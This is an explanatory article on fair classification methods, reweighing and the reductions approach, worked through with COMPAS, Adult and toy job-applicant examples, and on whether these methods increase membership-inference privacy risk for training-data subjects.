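# Reweighing and the reductions approach to fair classification, and their effects on privacy

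## What a fair classifier must do and how a model reveals its training data

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "will repay" or "will not repay", to each case it receives. A learning algorithm builds it from training data, which consists of past cases with recorded labels. Fair classification aims to produce classifiers whose decisions or mistakes are spread evenly across groups such as men and women. Two standard methods are reweighing, which gives some past cases more weight than others before training starts, and the reductions approach, which repeatedly retrains an ordinary learning algorithm with different penalties on its predictions until a fairness condition holds. Both change how closely the finished model fits the people in its training data. An outsider can sometimes tell from a model's answers alone whose records were used to train it, and a closer fit can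 make this easier.

In parts of the United States, officials use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the people it affects need both equal treatment and privacy. The news organisation ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, a Northpointe product that Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Chang and Shokri (2020) point out in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* that the training data for a reoffending model consists of people with a criminal past, so a person may badly want to hide being in it.

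(In Broward County itself there was little left to hide. Florida's open-records laws let ProPublica request two years of scores, covering 18,610 people. The worry applies to places that keep such records closed.)

### Groups, cells and fairness gaps

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) splits each training example into three parts. For a loan, the features X might be income, past payments and the amount borrowed. The protected attribute A is the characteristic across which the classifier has to be fair, such as race. The label Y records whether the person defaulted. Examples with the same value of A form a group, and examples with the same values of both A and Y form a cell, such as Black borrowers who did not default. Two groups and two labels make four cells.

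Deleting the protected attribute A does not guarantee a fair classifier, because other features can stand in for it, as postcode often does for race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these stand-ins redundant encodings, and *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) found that removing the attribute does not always remove the discrimination. The usual fairness definitions therefore compare a model's outputs across groups, regardless of its inputs.

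ProPublica's counts are enough to work through all of them. ProPublica treated scores of 1 to 4 out of 10 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk, then checked who was arrested again within two years.

| Cell | Scored low risk | Scored higher risk | Total | Share scored low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 | 55.2% |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 | 28.0% |
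| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 | 76.5% |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 | 47.7% |

Defendants want low scores, so we treat a low score as the positive prediction (Ŷ = 1) and not reoffending as the positive label (Y = 1).

**Demographic parity** holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. Here 1,522 of 3,696 Black defendants (41.2%) scored low, against 1,600 of 2,454 white defendants (65.2%). The fairness gap is the largest difference between groups in whatever rate the chosen definition compares, so for demographic parity it is 0.240. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination with the same subtraction. In their toy example, employers accept four of five men and two of five women, which gives 0.40. Others prefer a ratio, as in the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines, under which no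 group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The ratio here is 0.63, though hiring rules do not govern bail.

Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity from earlier work. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect forecast when outcome rates differ between the groups. In the table, 48.6% of Black and 60.6% of white defendants did not reoffend, so a perfectly accurate score would still have a demographic parity gap of 0.121.

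How strong that second objection is depends on whether the labels can be trusted. Kamiran and Calders start from cases where they can't be, such as an employment bureau whose records show white men systematically favoured for senior posts. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would repeat the favouritism. Arrest records may be unreliable too, since ProPublica quotes researchers who thought bias in the justice system might distort measured reoffending.

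**Equalised odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a remedy, takes the labels as given. Among people with the same true label, every group must receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every a, for y = 0 and for y = 1.

To measure the equalised-odds gap, we compare Black and white defendants who had the same outcome. Among those who did not reoffend, 55.2% of Black and 76.5% of white defendants scored low, a difference of 0.214. Among those who did, 28.0% of Black and 47.7% of white defendants scored low, a difference of 0.197. The gap is the larger of the two differences, 0.214, and would be zero for a perfect forecast.

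**Equal opportunity** is a weaker version that checks only people with the favourable label. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in every group. In the table its gap is again 0.214. Papers differ in which label they call positive, and this can change the gap. ProPublica codes reoffending as the positive outcome, so the same formula would compare reoffenders and give 0.197.

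COMPAS looks nearly even on another comparison. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Hardt and colleagues cite a result that a score with this kind of consistency within each group, called calibration, does not in general also satisfy equalised odds. So calling a classifier "fair" means little without naming the definition, and the methods below require choosing one first.

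*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports an error in how ProPublica built the two-year data set behind these counts. The error inflated the reoffending rate to 45.1%; correcting the cutoff on screening dates gives 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the equalised-odds figures above are fairly safe. The 0.121 for a perfect forecast is less reliable because it depends on the reoffending rates. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) relays findings that COMPAS and two other popular data sets, Adult and German Credit, are unsuitable for comparing fairness methods. Researchers still use all three, including in the privacy tests.

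In practice, training allows a gap up to some small tolerance c instead of requiring it to be exactly zero. Training can check the gap only on the training data, and the gap among new people may be much larger.

### Where a fairness method intervenes

Pre-processing methods change the training data, or the weights on it, before training. In-processing methods change the training process. Post-processing methods adjust the finished model's outputs.

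Reweighing is a pre-processing method. The reductions approach usually counts as in-processing, although Agarwal and colleagues stress that it treats the learner as a black box, repeatedly running an ordinary algorithm and changing only the penalty for each mistake. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds is post-processing. It needs only the original prediction and the person's group, and it sometimes decides a case at random. This difference matters for privacy because adjusting outputs leaves the underlying model's fit unchanged, while reweighing and the reductions approach both produce a new fit.

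### Confidence, loss and overfitting

Most classifiers compute a probability for each label before they settle on one. The probability that a model assigns to a label is its confidence in that label. Loss turns this into a penalty, small when the model gives the true label high probability:

loss = −ln(confidence in the true label).

When the model's confidence in the true label is 0.99, the loss is 0.010. The loss rises to 0.105 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.916 at 0.4, and about 3 at 0.05, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training consists largely of adjusting the model until its average loss on the training examples is low.

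A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee a low loss on anyone else. A model with enough freedom can overfit, meaning that it fits quirks of particular records that do not recur in new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the size of overfitting as the expected loss on a fresh example from the population minus the expected loss on a training example, averaged over the training sets one might have drawn. In practice, one estimates it as the loss on a test set, held back from training, minus the training loss.

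Suppose, unrealistically, that a model has confidence 0.9 in the true label of every training example and 0.4 in the true label of every other example. Its loss is then 0.105 on training examples and 0.916 on the others, so overfitting is 0.916 − 0.105 = 0.811. Someone who knows a defendant's features and true label can send the features to the model and check its confidence in that label. If the confidence is 0.9, the defendant was in the training data, and if it is 0.4, the defendant was not. Guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data is called membership inference. Examples that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members.

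In real models, the losses of members and non-members overlap, so guessing membership from the loss is only somewhat more accurate than chance. A simpler rule is to guess "member" whenever the model gets the label right. Suppose the model is right on 90% of its training examples and 70% of new ones. The rule then correctly identifies 90% of members and 30% of non-members. If the two groups are equally common, it succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In general, its success rate is one half plus half the difference between training and test accuracy. Yeom and colleagues proved that for some attacks the advantage over guessing is directly proportional to overfitting, and they found the same dependence in experiments on models that did not meet the proof's assumptions.

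Overfitting is enough for membership inference, but Yeom and colleagues showed that it is not necessary. They built a malicious training procedure whose models predict new cases about as well as honestly trained ones, yet reveal exactly who was in the training data. Even without sabotage, a small average gap between training and test accuracy can hide a large gap in a small cell. If training accuracy beats test accuracy by 40 points in a cell that makes up 2% of the data, that cell adds only 0.8 of a point to the overall gap. Nobody would notice the addition, but people in that cell would be badly exposed. Any measurement of leakage in a fair model therefore has to go cell by cell.

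### When membership is itself sensitive

Membership inference, which means working out whether someone was in a data set, does harm when people had to meet some condition to be included. Yeom and colleagues give the example of health research, where telling a study's patients from its healthy comparison group could reveal an illness. Wired-Gov's *Privacy attacks on AI models* describes a model trained on hospital records to predict when patients will go home. An attack on that model could reveal that someone had been in hospital, even if it uncovered nothing else about them. Membership inference tells an attacker almost nothing new if the data cover nearly everyone in a country or if the list of people is already public.

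Regulators in Britain and the European Union treat this as a risk to manage. The ICO's *Information security and integrity*, part of the British data protection regulator's audit toolkit, includes a control against membership inference. Under *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in its training set, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Slides from EDPB (2025) list membership inference among the attacks to test when assessing a claim of anonymity. EU data protection law applies only to personal data, so whether a model is anonymous can decide whether the law covers its use. A fairness method that made people in the training set easier to spot could therefore weaken a developer's claim that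 a model is anonymous.

### What fairness training could change

Suppose an ordinary model does poorly on a small cell, with confidence 0.5 in the true label for each training example and 0.4 for each new one. The losses are 0.693 and 0.916, a gap of 0.223. A fairness method then pushes the model to do better on this cell, and training confidence rises to 0.9. If the model has learned a pattern that holds for the whole cell, confidence on new examples might also rise, say to 0.85, and the loss gap shrinks to about 0.06. If it has only memorised the training records, confidence on new examples stays at 0.4 and the gap grows to 0.811. The fairness gap on the training data is the same in both cases. A method might also reach equality by doing worse on another cell, which makes nobody in the small cell easier to identify.

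Published tests have given conflicting results on whether a method that changes the loss on one group's training examples also changes how exposed that group is, and in which direction. Chang and Shokri concluded that fairness reduces privacy, mostly for the people the fairness constraint is meant to help. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tried a wider set of fairness methods, including reweighing and the reductions approach, and found no uniform increase in exposure. The effect varied with the type of model, the size of the cell and the method.

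## Reweighing the training examples

Reweighing changes how much each record counts during training but leaves the records and their labels unchanged. Kamiran and Calders show the steps with a toy example of ten job applicants.

### Computing the weights

The weight of a cell is the share of the data it would have if group and label were independent, divided by the share it actually has:

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

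Women make up 50% of the applicants, and employers accepted 60% of all applicants. If acceptance had nothing to do with sex, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

| Cell | People | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
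| Women, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, employers accept three of five women and three of five men, so the gap is zero. Weighting doesn't change the totals of five women, five men and six acceptances.

Most learners apply the weights by multiplying each example's loss by its weight, so the one rejected man counts as two. The method has no fairness tolerance c to set, because its target is always a gap of exactly zero in the weighted data. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by P(A = a) gives W(a, y) = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | A = a), so a cell gets a weight above 1 when its label is rarer within its group than in the data as a whole.

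### How the weights change each cell's loss

A model whose only input is the applicant's sex has two numbers to learn, the probability of acceptance for women and for men. Its loss is lowest when each equals the share of acceptances in that group. Without weights, the model learns 0.4 for women and 0.8 for men, and reweighing changes both to 0.6.

| Cell | Confidence in true label | Loss | Change in loss |
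|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.916 → 0.511 | −0.405 |
| Women, rejected | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.511 → 0.916 | +0.405 |
| Men, accepted | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.223 → 0.511 | +0.288 |
| Men, rejected | 0.2 → 0.4 | 1.609 → 0.916 | −0.693 |

The loss falls for accepted women and rejected men, whose weights are above 1, and rises for rejected women and accepted men. In this model the change is −ln W, since the loss goes from −ln P(Y = y | A = a) to −ln P(Y = y). The average loss over the ten applicants rises from 0.587 to 0.673, because the unweighted model already had the lowest average loss possible with one predicted probability for each sex.

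The loss drops most for the one rejected man, who makes up the smallest cell. This doesn't reveal that he was in the training data, because the model predicts 0.6 for every man, so a rejected man outside the training data also has a loss of 0.916. To single him out, a model would need enough inputs and enough flexibility to treat him differently from other men.

With more inputs, the weights change each person's odds, the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. If the model has sex among its inputs and fits the weighted data well, the weights multiply every woman's odds by 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 and every man's by 0.75 / 2 = 0.375. A woman and a man who each had a 0.5 probability of acceptance now have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.27. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez et al., 2026) gives the same rule in logarithms for logistic regression, a standard model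 that adds up its inputs into a single score. Kamiran and Calders prefer a classifier that uses sex during learning but not when making decisions. The weights then act through features that correlate with sex, and their effect is less predictable.

### Resampling

Some learners can't use weights without substantial changes. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) gives the example of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by looking at the most similar training cases. For such learners, Kamiran and Calders change the number of records instead. They grow or shrink each cell to its weighted count, so the ten applicants become three accepted women, two rejected women, three accepted men and two rejected men.

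Uniform sampling picks the records to copy or drop at random. Preferential sampling trains a preliminary model to estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance, then copies and drops the borderline cases, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have changed the outcome there. Among the ten applicants, it drops a rejected woman who scored 40% and an accepted man who scored 69%. It copies an accepted woman who scored 76% and the rejected man, who scored 30%.

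Unlike weighting, resampling changes who is in the training data. The credit-scoring study *The more the merrier* (2025) draws all its records with replacement, so a record can appear several times or not at all. In a large cell with weight W, the chance that a given record never appears is about e^(−W), which is 51% for a weight of 0.67 and 14% for a weight of 2. The trained model can reveal very little about people whose records were not drawn, but someone whose record was drawn three times has more influence on the model than they would without resampling.

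### Tests on census data

Kamiran and Calders ran their main experiment on Census Income, the data set now usually called Adult. It covers 48,842 people and records whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women did, a gap of 19.45 points. These rates give a weight of 2.19 to high-earning women, who are the smallest group at about 1,770 people, or 3.6% of the data. High-earning men get a weight of 0.79, other women 0.85 and other men 1.09.

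The researchers trained on altered data and tested on untouched data. A decision tree, which classifies people through a series of yes-or-no questions, had a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions. Removing the sex column left the gap at 16.65. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. For a classifier based on the seven nearest neighbours, preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. Reweighing kept accuracy high, but both it and uniform sampling gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and gap than the paper's other method, which changes labels.

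These accuracy losses are small compared with what a perfect classifier would lose by reaching parity. Kamiran and Calders proved that, if the overall rate of positive predictions stays fixed, a perfect classifier loses 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) points of accuracy for each point by which the gap narrows. On Census Income that is 0.44 points, so closing the whole gap would lower its accuracy by 8.6 points. The decision tree lost only 1.75 points while narrowing the gap by 13, probably because most of the predictions that changed had been uncertain.

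They also found that pre-processing works best with unstable learners, whose models change a lot when a few training records change. This sensitivity is bad for privacy because it makes it easier to tell which records were in the training data.

Later tests with other models gave more mixed results. Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, tried five kinds of classifier on Adult and COMPAS. Nearest neighbours hardly changed, as expected, because it takes no weights. Most of the others improved slightly. The decision tree had almost certainly already seen the cases it was tested on, which would explain why it looked best. Its gaps in error rates fell to zero, and so did its Theil index, a measure of how unevenly mistakes fall on individuals. A Theil index of zero practically requires every prediction to be right,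 and no decision tree predicts new census records perfectly.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, mostly trained models on artificial records that imitate real ones under a formal privacy guarantee. Reweighing steadily improved demographic parity in their experiments, but it often measurably reduced predictive performance.

### Running it with current software

Researchers usually run reweighing through AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit from IBM. Its reweighing routine returns the data unchanged along with a weight for each example, multiplied by any weight the example already had. Returning weights with the data doesn't fit the conventions of scikit-learn, the most common Python library for ordinary classifiers, so the toolkit includes a wrapper called ReweighingMeta.

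The default settings can cause problems. If the user names no protected attribute, the routine uses all of those in the data set and forms a group for every combination of their values. Two sexes, five racial categories and two labels make 20 cells, some of them tiny. Defrance and colleagues looked in the toolkit's documentation for the fairness definition that reweighing is meant to satisfy and could not find one. Fairlearn, the other well-known toolkit, offers the reductions approach, but Defrance and colleagues do not list reweighing among its methods.

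According to DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, the newest version of AIF360 is 0.6.1 and the last update was in April 2024. The package's age matters little here, because computing the weights takes only a handful of counts and a few lines of code. Anyone writing that code should compute the weights on the training examples alone and measure the gap on unweighted test examples.

### Parity in the data but not in the predictions

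Reweighing guarantees demographic parity in the weighted training data, but not in the model's predictions. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, measured the demographic parity gap in both on the Adult dataset. Reweighing reduced the gap in the data from 0.195 to 0.000. The gap in a logistic regression's predictions shrank at most decision thresholds but did not vanish.

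Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues help explain the leftover gap. They generated 3,000 data sets of 10,000 people, some of whom had a medical event such as an illness. In one version, group A made up 20% of the people, and 13.5% of its members had the event, compared with 10% of group B. Reweighing cut the gap in positive prediction rates only from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

About half of the prediction gap remained because reweighing removes only the difference between the groups' overall rates. The simulation gave each member of group A log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) 0.70 higher than an otherwise identical member of group B. The overall rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by only 0.34 in log-odds, because averaging over people with very different risks shrinks the difference. Reweighing removes this 0.34 and leaves 0.36, about half of the original 0.70.

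Reweighing brought this improvement but raised the share of group A's real cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. When the group with more cases was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points. Weighting moves each group towards the overall rate, and a large group is already close to that rate because it largely determines it. Of the six kinds of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried, the decision tree started with almost no difference in miss rates between the groups, and reweighing created one of 4.3 points.

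Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier, so it would not have revealed any of this. The failure shows only in the gap among predictions on test data and in the error rates of each cell. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whether the labels are correct. The simulated labels were, but real medical records may miss cases in a group that doctors rarely screen. Such a group looks healthier in the data than it is, and reweighing would raise its predicted risk, perhaps rightly.

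Equalised odds requires different weights or a different method. *FairReweighing* (2025) derives weights for equalised odds in models that predict a number instead of a label. The reductions approach can target equalised odds directly because it checks the model's own predictions during training.

### Large weights on a few people

An example gets a large weight when its label is common overall but very rare in its group. A group doesn't get large weights just because it is small. For example, a group of 100 people with the same acceptance rate as everyone else gets weights of 1.

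Suppose employers accepted 60% of 10,000 applicants but rejected only two people in one group of 100. If acceptance were independent of group, about 40 people in that group would have been rejected, so the two rejected people each get a weight of 20. If the sample had happened to include three such people, the weight would have been 13.3, and with one it would have been 40. With none, the formula divides by zero, and neither reweighing nor resampling can help because there are no examples to weight or copy.

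A flexible model can cut its weighted loss a great deal by fitting those two records exactly, but this may teach it nothing about other rejected people in the group. The model would then look fair on the training data, while the two people would become easy to identify. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports this risk for a related method that keeps raising the weight of groups on which a language model does badly. Without strong regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme solutions), the extra weight can lead the model to memorise narrow patterns within those groups. Stronger regularisation improved the results for every group in that test.

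The largest weight and the number of people who have it are known before training starts. After training, a much lower loss on a cell's training examples than on its test examples is a warning sign of overfitting. Repeating the whole procedure with several random splits of the data also helps, because a result that depends on two people will vary widely from one split to the next.

### Networks that fit every training example

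Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training example, because they influence which ones it gets wrong. A large neural network may be able to fit them all. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but this influence had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the training data.

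They then took a majority vote over nine random starting points for each weighting and compared the results. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label. Models with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weighting made no more difference than changing the starting point.

Earlier proofs about simpler networks suggested why. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores more extreme. For an example whose score is a distance m on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by a weight W gives e^(−(m − ln W)), the same as moving the example ln W closer to the boundary. A weight of 256 moves it only 5.5 closer, and a typical reweighing weight of 2 moves it 0.7. A shift of 0.7 can change decisions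 while typical scores are around 1 or 2, but it hardly matters once they reach 50.

This also fits what Byrd and Lipton found about remedies. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the scores from growing without limit, restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scores and restored none of it. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions. So when resampling is used with a fully fitted network, copying a record works like giving it a weight of 2, and the effect fades in the same way, while dropping a record has a lasting effect because the network never trains on it.

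Newer work has largely confirmed that the effect of the weights fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image test with the same result. *Contextures* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, weighted and unweighted training end at the same model when the model has more parameters than there are training examples, even if the weights change during training.

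In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied what happens before that point. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 images for each of two digits and ten for each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace, by about step 70. Weights therefore still work if training stops early, as it often does. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, whereas the effect of extreme weights on it took more than 100 passes to settle.

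Evidence about the alternatives is mixed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 result that dropping majority-group examples works in very large models where raising the weight of the minority fails, but also a later comparison in which weighting and resampling did about equally well on common benchmarks. Another option is to train the network normally and then retrain only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that this helped when the retraining examples were new to the network and better balanced between groups than the original data, but brought no improvement when the balance stayed the same. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights for this last step, where the model can no longer fit every training example and the weights matter again.

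The fading of the weights' effect is easy to spot. The weighted and unweighted networks make nearly the same predictions, both classify almost every training example correctly in every cell, and a fairness gap that shrank early in training widens again. By then the loss on the training examples is close to zero with or without weights, so reweighing should make little difference to anyone's privacy risk. A privacy test that finds no added risk from reweighing in a large network may therefore have tested weights that had no effect. If the fairness gap in the same run did not shrink, the test is no evidence that reweighing is safe.

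## Training with the reductions approach

Reweighing calculates its weights from counts made before training and doesn't check the trained model's predictions. The reductions approach trains a model, measures the fairness gap in its predictions, changes the weights (and sometimes the labels) in response, and trains again, often dozens of times. In computer science, reducing a problem means turning it into one that existing software can solve. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the hard problem of finding the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness constraint to a series of ordinary training runs with weighted examples.

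### Fairness as linear constraints

Take demographic parity, and let r be the share of all training examples that get a positive prediction and r_a the share within group a. The method requires every r_a to lie within some bound b of r, which gives two inequalities per group:

r_a − r ≤ b and r − r_a ≤ b.

Demographic parity requires each group's positive prediction rate to lie within b of the overall rate. If every group meets this requirement, no two groups' rates differ by more than 2b, so a fairness tolerance of c calls for b = c/2. Equalised odds works the same way within each label. The positive prediction rate for each group with a given label has to lie within b of the rate among everyone with that label. With two groups and two labels, demographic parity takes four inequalities and equalised odds takes eight, because each rate has an upper and a lower limit.

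Agarwal and colleagues write the whole set of fairness constraints as Mμ(h) ≤ b. Here μ(h) is the list of rates for classifier h, and each row of the matrix M uses ones, minus ones and zeros to select the rates to compare. A fairness definition fits this form if each rate is an average over a set of people that does not depend on the classifier. Equal opportunity and equal accuracy across groups fit, but calibration and predictive parity do not. Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be right equally often in every group, and the set of people who receive positive predictions depends on the classifier. So the method could even out the COMPAS error rates, but it could not use predictive parity, on which COMPAS looked nearly fair, as a constraint.

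### Mixtures of classifiers

In the earlier example of ten job applicants, employers accepted two of the five women and four of the five men. A classifier that sees only sex and answers yes or no can follow one of four rules.

| Rule | Mistakes out of 10 | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accept men only | 3 | 1 |
| Accept everyone | 4 | 0 |
| Accept no one | 6 | 0 |
| Accept women only | 7 | 1 |

Suppose the fairness tolerance is 0.2, so that b = 0.1. The best single rule within the tolerance is to accept everyone, which makes four mistakes. A randomised classifier can do better by using that rule with probability 0.8 and accepting only men with probability 0.2. Every man is then accepted, and each woman has an 80% chance. The gap in acceptance rates is exactly 0.2, and the expected number of mistakes is 3.8.

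Mixing also makes the search easier. A mixture's error and rates are weighted averages of its members' errors and rates, so finding the best mixture is a linear problem, in which any local optimum is also a global optimum.

### A price on each violation

Write v_k(Q) for the left-hand side of inequality k when the randomised classifier is Q. The method gives each inequality a price λ_k, which is zero or more, and adds the priced violations to the error:

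L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ_k λ_k (v_k(Q) − b).

This is a Lagrangian, the standard way to build constraints into the quantity to minimise. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a game in which the learner chooses Q to make L small and an opponent chooses the multipliers to make L large. The opponent gains by raising the multiplier on any inequality the classifier breaks, and the best multiplier is zero where the classifier has room to spare. At the equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice, and Q is the most accurate mixture that meets the constraints. The sum of the multipliers is limited to B, because otherwise the opponent could respond to any violation by raising a multiplier indefinitely.

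### The training problem in each round

Once the prices are fixed, the learner faces a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each training example has one cost for a negative prediction and another for a positive one. For demographic parity these are

- cost of predicting 0: 1 if the true label is 1, otherwise 0;
- cost of predicting 1: 1 if the true label is 0, otherwise 0, plus an adjustment d_a that depends only on the group.

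The adjustment is d_a = λ_a/p_a − Σλ, where p_a is the group's share of the data, λ_a is the penalty on group a getting too many positives minus the penalty on it getting too few, and Σλ is the sum of λ_a over the groups. The adjustments average to zero over the data. With five women and five men, for example, an adjustment of −0.5 for accepting a woman means an adjustment of +0.5 for accepting a man.

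Any learner that accepts example weights can solve this. Each example's weight is the difference between its two costs, and its training label is the prediction with the lower cost. The table shows the result for discounts of 0.5 and 1.2 on women.

| Cell | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting (0.5) | Weight, label | Cost of accepting (1.2) | Weight, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5, accept | −1.2 | 2.2, accept |
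| Women, rejected | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, reject | −0.2 | 0.2, **accept** |
| Men, accepted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, accept | 1.2 | 0.2, **reject** |
| Men, rejected | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, reject | 2.2 | 2.2, reject |

At a discount of 0.5, the accepted women weigh 3 in total and the rejected women 1.5, so the sex-only learner accepts women. It still accepts men, because the accepted men weigh 2 and the rejected men 1.5, and the gap is zero. At 1.2, the discount exceeds the penalty for a mistake, which is 1, so the labels of rejected women and accepted men flip. The learner then accepts only women, and the gap is as large as at the start but in the other direction. The learner starts accepting women at a discount of 0.2 and stops accepting men at 0.6.

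Flipped labels continue to affect a large neural network after it fits every training example, because it fits the wrong labels too, whereas the effect of weights fades.

### Updating the prices

The opponent sets its prices by exponentiated gradient, a rule that multiplies a price up or down according to how badly the last classifier did. Each inequality has a running score θ_k, which starts at zero. After each round, the score changes by the step size η times the amount by which the new classifier overshot the bound, v_k − b. The prices are then

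λ_k = B × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)).

The 1 in the denominator represents the unused part of the bound on the sum of the Lagrange multipliers, and it allows all the multipliers to decrease together when no constraint is violated.

This example runs the game on the ten applicants with B = 1, η = 1 and b = 0.1. In round 1 all four multipliers are 0.2 and cancel out, so the learner trains an ordinary model, which accepts only men. Women's acceptance rate is 0.5 below the overall rate and men's is 0.5 above it. The scores for "too few women" and "too many men" rise to 0.4, and the other two fall to −0.6. The multipliers for the first pair become 0.29 and those for the second pair 0.11, which lowers the loss for accepting a woman by 0.37. In round 2 the learner therefore accepts everyone.

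With no violation left, every score drops by 0.1 a round and the discount shrinks slowly. In round 19 the discount falls just below 0.2, the learner returns to accepting only men, and the discount jumps back to about 0.37. Over many rounds, the learner chooses the men-only rule a fifth of the time, which gives the 80/20 mixture worked out above.

The algorithm outputs the average of the models from all rounds, a randomised classifier that picks each round's model with equal probability. To decide when to stop, it also averages the Lagrange multipliers. It then calculates how much the learner could gain by switching to its best response to the average multipliers, and how much the opponent could gain by setting the multiplier on the most violated constraint to its maximum and the rest to zero. The algorithm stops when the larger gain, ν_t, falls below a chosen threshold ν. Finding the learner's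 best response can take a second training run in each round.

### A single classifier by grid search

A randomised classifier can give the same applicant different answers on different days, which some organisations will not accept. Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler variant that skips the game. It tries a grid of cost adjustments, trains one model for each and keeps the one with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups, demographic parity needs only a one-dimensional grid, because the decrease in cost for one group determines the increase for the other. Equalised odds needs two dimensions, one for each label. With four groups, demographic parity needs three dimensions and equalised odds needs six, and Agarwal and colleagues judged that both would take too much computation.

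Reweighing turns out to be one point on the grid for equalised odds, as a footnote in the 2018 paper mentions. In that grid each cell has its own adjustment d, so a positive example weighs 1 − d and a negative example 1 + d. The adjustments that reproduce reweighing's weights for the ten applicants are:

| Cell | Reweighing weight | Adjustment d | Share of data | Share × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
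| Women, accepted | 1.5 | −0.5 | 20% | −0.1 |
| Men, accepted | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40% | +0.1 |
| Women, rejected | 0.67 | −0.33 | 30% | −0.1 |
| Men, rejected | 2 | 1 | 10% | +0.1 |

The grid requires the entries in the last column to sum to zero within each label, and they do, because reweighing leaves the weighted number of acceptances and rejections unchanged.

Reweighing was designed for demographic parity, but its weights correspond to a point on the equalised-odds grid. The demographic parity grid has one adjustment per group, so the weights of a group's positive and negative examples always add up to 2 until the labels flip, whereas reweighing's add up to 2.17 for women and 2.75 for men. Reweighing's predictions don't necessarily satisfy equalised odds, since most points on the equalised-odds grid don't. But a grid search that includes reweighing's point cannot do worse than reweighing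 on the training data with the same learner. Reweighing is a single guess at the right weights, made without looking at any predictions.

### What the bounds guarantee

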